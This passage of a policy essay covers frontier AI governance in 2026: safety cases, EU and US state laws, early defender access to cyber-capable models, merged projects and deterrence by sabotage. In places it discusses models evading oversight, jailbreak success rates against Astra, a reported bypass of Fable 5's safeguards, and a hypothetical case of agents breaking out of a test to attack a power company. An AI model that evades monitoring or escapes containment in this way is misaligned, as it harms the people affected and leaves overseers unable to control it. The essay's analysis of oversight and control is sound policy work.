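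Another check came later that month, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough) as a long-term aim, since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

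According to 卜淑情's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines have a second member of staff look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI publishes what it learns from serious incidents.

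This is stronger than the arrangement in the Preparedness Framework, because a single senior reviewer can stop a run instead of advising against it. It also applies before anyone outside the company has used the model. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and OpenAI can change the guidelines. The technical part of the safety case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, so it is mainly about whether the model will misbehave, and even a perfect case would not rule out a model that does whatever its owner asks.

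Laws are harder for a company to set aside. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so a developer that keeps its best model for its own research may not have to answer to the Commission for it, even if the model is more dangerous than anything it sells.

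California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers internal use more directly. It requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both the Californian and European laws, applies to released models, but to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from getting around oversight. That wording fits a model that evades the company's oversight much better than an executive who misuses one.

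Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor with a legal duty to report should be harder to dismiss than an invited evaluator, but the audits will miss a model used only inside the company unless auditors examine internal use as well as products. They will also come too late if somebody builds the first advanced AI before 2028.

| Arrangement | Basis | Model used only inside the company | Power of outsiders to stop it |
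|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Yes, if the company gives access | None |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Company guidelines | Yes, from training onwards | None |
| EU AI Act | Law | Often not | The Commission can restrict or withdraw models that the Act covers |
| California's act | Law | Yes, through risk assessments and reports | No direct power to halt training |
| Illinois's audits | Law, from 2028 | Depends on what the auditors examine | Depends on how officials use the findings |

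The voluntary arrangements therefore apply to internal models sooner, while the laws are harder to abandon. The two also overlap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly rely on the safety frameworks companies write for themselves. Such a law can punish a company for breaking its promises, but this gives the company a reason to promise less.

By December OpenAI was asking for shared rules requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before its AI exceeded an agreed level of ability. It argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal. The proposal did not specify the first level or how a developer would pass the safety check.

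Reporting delays also limit what outsiders can do. Kokotajlo notes that the public may currently learn of a breakthrough six months after the company does. He thinks this delay would be unacceptable once a company had fully automated its research, because so much could happen inside its data centres in that time. Protection for whistleblowers would help, as long as the company still employed enough people to notice what was happening.

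None of these arrangements is mainly designed to stop an owner from misusing an obedient system. Forethought proposes using government contracts to help prevent this. A contract could limit how officials use a company's AI, and give both the company and the government a veto over especially dangerous projects. Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one company's secret loyalties wouldn't affect every weapon. That isn't possible while only one developer has a system good enough to buy. Forethought argues that the protections must be in place before AI can give substantial help with a coup, because a leader with that help might be able to remove them.

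## Protecting everyone else while one system leads

Even if one developer keeps its system perfectly safe, the next developer's system could still harm people. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) call a measure local if it makes one AI safe, and global if it deals with every AI that anyone might build. Monitoring a company's model is local, while a worldwide ban on dangerous projects would be global. A local measure can become global if every developer adopts it, or if the first safe AI keeps dangerous ones from appearing.

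*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) explains why making a single project safe may not be enough. If every AI project carries some risk that its system will suddenly become far more capable and cause a catastrophe, the chance of survival shrinks exponentially until something ends the period of risk. If there are 20 projects, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. Making one project perfectly safe raises this only to 38 per cent. If that project also halved the risk from each of the other 19, the chance would rise to 62 per cent.

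### Four ways to deal with every AI

Dewey groups the global strategies into four types: international coordination, a sovereign AI, an AI-empowered project, and some other decisive technological advantage.

International coordination means that states agree to limit or inspect AI projects. Turchin and colleagues discuss an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members would accept inspections in return for access to one another's results. The agency would need sanctions or force to stop a country that refused to join. Turchin and colleagues doubt that governments would accept such a powerful agency unless a spectacular accident frightened them first.

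A sovereign AI is a superintelligence that acts on its own across the world and prevents dangerous AIs from appearing. If its makers got its aims wrong, nobody could correct it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a weaker version, an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people and connected to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would keep order while people worked out how to build something better. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would require solving nearly all the problems it was supposed to give people time to solve.

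In an AI-empowered project, people stay in charge and use their AI to help stop dangerous projects or make them safe. This needs only the system the leader already has, so it suits a period when one system is dominant. It is also the type that looks most like a coup, because a group that can shut down any AI project in the world can probably also shut down a newspaper or an opposition party.

The remaining type relies on some other technology, such as new weapons, to give one country enough power to enforce a ban. This avoids trusting an AI to enforce it, but the country would have to be trustworthy, and no country has such a technology.

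Dewey also distinguishes between a proactive AI, which prevents other AIs from being built, and a reactive AI, which limits the danger from other AIs when they begin to improve rapidly. A reactive AI allows an AI ecology to develop, but it has to notice a dangerous system early enough to stop it, whereas a proactive AI can act against a project that has barely started.

The leader could also give or sell its safety methods to other developers. Turchin and colleagues think many would want them, because nobody benefits from an AI that ignores its owner. But the same methods would help an owner with bad aims, since they make an AI do what its owner asks.

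### Early access for defenders

A leader can also protect people without any power over other developers. It can let defenders use its system first, help them repair the weaknesses they find, and then release it more widely. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in cybersecurity.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, and it had no safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses. It therefore gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft,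 JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

OpenAI responded a week later by widening its own programme for vetted defenders. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes plans to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, starting with a version of GPT-5.4 that allows more security work.

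| Date in 2026 | Whose access changed | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 partners and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Anthropic's customers | Fable 5, which blocks security work that could also help attackers |
| 12 June | All customers lost access | Neither Fable 5 nor its less restricted version, Mythos 5 |
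| 21 August | Business customers of Anthropic's scanning tool | Results from Mythos 5, without direct use of the model |
| September | A small group of testers, with more defenders to follow | Astra's advanced cyber abilities |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers | Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocks |

The June expansion brought in providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

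OpenAI released Astra but restricted its most dangerous abilities. Ordinary customers got a version with strong cyber safeguards, and at first only the testers could use the model for advanced security work. On launch day, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reported that OpenAI would also support defenders who couldn't afford its tools. OpenAI plans to provide this $1 billion in support over six months, as credits, access and training rather than cash.

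OpenAI's approach brings a model's other benefits to the public sooner, but it relies heavily on the safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past Astra, the chance of at least one success would be 59 per cent. The attacker would still have to get past separate filters and account monitoring, so the true chance should be lower. Anthropic's initial approach avoided this problem by not releasing the model to the public.

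Anthropic later found a way to help more defenders without letting them use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a security product that runs Mythos 5 in the background and gives the customer only a particular result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer can't ask the model to write an attack. This would suit a dominant system well, because a hospital can use repaired software without having access to the AI that repaired it.

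### Whether defenders have enough time

A head start protects people only if defenders can finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable system. When a researcher finds a flaw, someone has to confirm it, tell the software's maintainers, write a patch and persuade users to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster than the steps that follow.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many depend on volunteers.

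| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate of how many it had found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported some flaws without checking them first, at the maintainers' request, so some reported flaws aren't among the confirmed ones. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly. By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch appears before they publish the flaw's details, so that users have time to install the patch. A typical flaw therefore takes about two months from report to publication.

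OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack after 16 days. That was barely enough time to write a typical patch, and far too little for most users to install it. Most attackers had to wait longer, because OpenAI also put safeguards on its models. A freely downloadable model may matter more, since users can remove its safeguards. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A separate estimate for Chinese developers was 8 to 11 months after Mythos Preview's announcement (December 2026 to March 2027).

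Maintainers can fix a single flaw within eight months, but thousands may take longer. If human checks kept confirming the model's findings at the same rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 suspected flaws would prove real and serious. Maintainers had patched only 75 by May, although Anthropic had probably missed some patches and many of the reports were recent. To patch the rest between 22 May and early December, maintainers would have had to fix about 19 a day.

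Companies that fix their own code can work much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning tool used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Software that depends on volunteers is therefore likely to be the most vulnerable. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source projects.

A dominant system could give defenders more time than Mythos Preview did. If the nearest follower has a tenth of the money and costs fall threefold a year, it has to wait about two years before it can afford a comparable system. But a more capable AI would probably find more flaws, including some that today's defenders can't repair without its help.

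Biological defences would take longer still, because they can't be sent over the internet like software patches. An advanced AI might help someone design a dangerous virus. In December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus, Britain became the first country to authorise a vaccine against it that had been through large-scale trials. Making enough doses for the world took much longer. An AI could speed up vaccine design more than trials or manufacturing. A leader with only seven months would do better to start with measures that work against many diseases, such as stockpiles of good masks, cleaner indoor air, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. It should probably also keep its system from giving dangerous biological help for longer than it restricts the system's cyber abilities.

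### Who decides which defenders come first

The owner of the leading system has to choose whom to protect first. Anthropic gave priority to organisations whose failure could affect the most people, which seems sensible. For most of the partners added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But companies left out of the first group had to defend themselves without the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

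The developers also profit from defence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This gives OpenAI a reason to serve many defenders, but also to favour those who pay. If only one developer had a comparable system, its customers couldn't go to a competitor, and it could demand almost anything in return for protection.

Governments can overrule the developer's choice. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only minor, previously known flaws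 that other public models could also find. It supported giving governments the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

The order showed that a government can restrain a leading developer within hours. It also cut off people outside the United States who were using the models for defence. Other countries would have good reason to want a system of their own, even a somewhat worse one.

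### One project or several

Some people would rather merge the leading developers than let them race. Turchin and colleagues describe a project modeled on the Manhattan Project that would bring the best researchers together to work on capability and safety at once. If it were years ahead, it would have a "safety time gap", extra time to make its system safe before anyone else could catch up.

Recent leads suggest that if the American developers had merged into a single project, their nearest competitor would have been months behind instead of days. Anthropic was 16 days ahead of OpenAI on the simulated network attack, but an estimated 8 to 11 months ahead of Chinese developers on general ability. These figures come from different tests, so the gain from merging is approximate. China might also respond to an American project by combining its own developers and giving them more chips.

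Turchin and colleagues add that the Manhattan Project took safety seriously, while later programmes in other countries were more careless. The project's scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. This is a hopeful precedent, but being first did not keep the United States careful for long. It sent its own soldiers into nuclear tests in the 1950s.

Security could also be easier with one project. Suppose that each of five projects has an independent 10 per cent chance each year of losing its model weights to a thief. The chance of at least one theft in a given year is then 41 per cent. A single project would be a more tempting target, but even if its chance of a theft rose to 30 per cent, a theft would still be less likely than with five projects.

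Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighed these points and tentatively opposed a merger. It found the effects on racing and security uncertain, since a single project could alarm China and attract more determined spies, but the danger of concentrated power was clearer. After a merger, customers could no longer switch to a competitor, and competitors' AIs could no longer search each other for secret loyalties. The merged project would also be closely tied to a government, so the people best able to restrain it might be the ones who wanted to misuse it.

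An international project would make it harder for any one country to take control. Proposals often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, which many countries fund and run together. Turchin and colleagues also mention the American financier Bernard Baruch's 1946 plan to put nuclear research under central international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs while the inspections began. A country that leads in AI would face the same difficulty, since it would have to give up some of its lead before it could be sure that the others would keep their promises.

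Even a trusted international project would have one system, or a few closely related ones, and so one set of faults. Members could reduce this danger by having separate teams within the project train different models. The project would lose some of the efficiency of merging, but the models could check one another's work. If every member had a veto, the project might also decide slowly, which would help with drastic proposals but hurt in an emergency. Turchin and colleagues thought in 2019 that the opportunity for a joint project might already be passing, because many large companies had started their own projects.

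### Spreading capability sooner

Governments and developers could help others catch up instead of keeping the best AI in one place. Naam favours this because he thinks a world where nearly everyone has capable AI would recover better from accidents and attacks.

Publishing the model weights spreads capability fastest. Defenders the developer has never heard of can use the model immediately, and no company or government can switch it off the way Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were switched off. But attackers get it on the same day, and they can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. If the developer later discovers a serious danger, it can't recall the copies.

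How much a model's public release helps attackers depends on how much defenders have already fixed. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw. If the number that have installed the patch rises from 100 to 900 before an attacker gets a capable model, the number exposed falls from 900 to 100. A model does much less harm if defenders get it several months before the public and use that time to fix flaws. A developer could therefore give defenders access before publishing the weights, and wait longer to publish if the model has abilities with no quick defence.

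Publishing a model's weights also adds less plurality than it seems to, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same faults. Separately trained models would differ more, but followers need computing power to train them. If the cost of training a given model falls threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget must wait 2.1 years to match the leader's model. If governments gave the follower enough computing power to raise its budget to half of the leader's, it would wait only 0.6 years. An AI ecology could then begin 18 months sooner, but defenders would have that much less time to prepare for a second system.

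The owner of a data centre can take back shared computing power, which isn't possible with shared model weights. The owner can also require safety tests and watch for suspicious use. This control also lets the owner choose which followers catch up. The credits that Anthropic and OpenAI give to defenders are a limited form of sharing, because recipients can use the companies' models but don't become independent developers.

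### When a lead provokes an attack

A country about to fall under a rival's control may prefer to attack while it still can. Strategists call this first-strike instability. Suppose a government rates permanent domination by a rival at −100 and a war now at −60, and believes the war would prevent domination. It prefers war if it thinks domination is otherwise more than 60 per cent likely. The rival knows this and may strike first, even if it never wanted to dominate anyone.

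Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that the danger arises if a nuclear-armed state believes an AI capable of taking over the world is coming, even if that belief is wrong. A company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could therefore make war more likely.

Turchin and colleagues make a related criticism of plans to have the first superintelligent AI prevent all others. If an American AI had to stop a Chinese project, China could reasonably treat this as an act of war. A government that heard of the plan might attack before the AI was ready. Even publishing the idea could do harm, because intelligence services might treat the project as a weapon and researchers might stop sharing their safety methods.

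Foresight concludes that people should avoid a dominant AI altogether, even one with good values. It proposes extending to AIs the checks that already exist among people and institutions. Each AI would have only the powers its job required, much as the US Constitution divides power among officials who can block one another. If every AI were small compared with all the others combined, each would benefit from rules that let it trade safely with the rest. People would also not have to agree on which values a single ruling AI should have.

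This would remove much of the reason to strike first, because no country would expect to lose everything to a rival's AI. But the proposal is hardest to use when one leader is already dominant, which is when people need it most, because that leader may gain more by breaking the rules than by trading. Voluntary trade also protects only those who have something to offer. Peaceful trade among people hasn't protected orangutans, which have nothing people want to buy except the forests they live in. Foresight argues that people could still specialise and trade even if AIs were better at everything, which is true as long as the AIs can't simply take what people have.

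Foresight's suggestions for inspection could be useful sooner. A developer might run an agreed test on its model and send outsiders only the result, with encryption protecting the weights and the test data. A country could then check that a rival's model met a shared standard without learning how to copy it. Foresight says these methods are still too expensive to use at large scale. They also can't reveal a second model in an undeclared data centre.

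### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can keep one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear balance of the Cold War. A state would start with espionage and covert interference, such as damaging a training run. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. They think states are already close to this situation, and that clear warnings, inspections and building data centres far from cities would make it more stable.

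A government would lose less from sabotage than from war, which makes a threat of sabotage more believable. If the government in the earlier example rates sabotage and its consequences at −10, it will act once it thinks domination is more than 10 per cent likely. A leader that expects this may decide not to seek dominance. But the lower threshold also means more attacks on projects that would never have dominated anyone, and each attack might start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

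Critics such as Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that states could tell when to act. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a company can improve its algorithms inside an ordinary data centre without other states noticing. A state might act too late if it waits for clear evidence, or attack a harmless project if it acts on weak evidence. Greater openness would help, but it could also make developers race more. Turchin and colleagues cite work by Bostrom suggesting that developers race less when none of them knows how capable the others are.

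It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy a copy of the weights stored elsewhere, and the owner can rebuild. The threat is more effective if, as in the argument from cost, the first advanced AI uses nearly all the chips that the richest project can afford, because the project can't easily replace them. A builder that can run half a million copies has much more computing capacity to spare and could move some copies to hidden or better protected sites.

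Nuclear deterrence also relies on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. A state that falls far enough behind in AI might lose the ability to sabotage the leader, especially if the leader's AI is good at finding and fixing flaws. The threat of sabotage may therefore work best while leads are short, and could stop working once one system is dominant.

### Attempts at joint restraint in 2026

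If all the leading developers slow down together, none of them loses ground to the others, and defenders have more time to prepare. Such an agreement requires a way to check that everyone is keeping it, and competition law may prevent developers from making one without a government's approval.

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps: admitting outside evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to take the first. Their pledges give outsiders a better view of their work, which any later agreement would need, but don't oblige either company to slow down when the other does.

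Later in September, six companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), but the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026).

The accord had some deadlines by December. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They will also announce, by the same date, a process for checking that their models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards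 are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises. But each company hires its own auditor, and the milestones concern how it supervises its own models. Turchin and colleagues would call the accord a set of local measures that six companies have adopted together. None of the milestones limits how capable a model may become or how quickly, and no Chinese developer has signed.

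The United States and China agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on AI after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, Reuters reported. The American announcement also included a channel for AI incidents. The two sides planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

| Arrangement | Who has agreed | What they have agreed to do | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first step | Anthropic and OpenAI | Admit outside evaluators | No |
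| Amodei's other steps | Nobody yet | Coordinate the pace of progress between companies, then cooperate between countries | No |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Keep talking and report incidents | No |

A channel for incidents could still prevent a war. If an American company's agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese power company, China might take this for a deliberate strike. A quick, honest explanation would give China a reason to wait, especially if the two sides had already used the channel for smaller incidents. The channel would be less helpful against the fear of domination, because a government planning to dominate its rival would also deny it.

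A joint slowdown that left out China would give defenders more time against American systems, but it would shrink the American lead. Suppose the leading American companies all stopped for 90 days while a Chinese developer eight months behind continued at the same pace. Defenders would gain 90 days before those companies produced anything stronger, which is as long as researchers normally allow for a patch before disclosing a flaw. By the end, the Chinese developer would be about five months behind.
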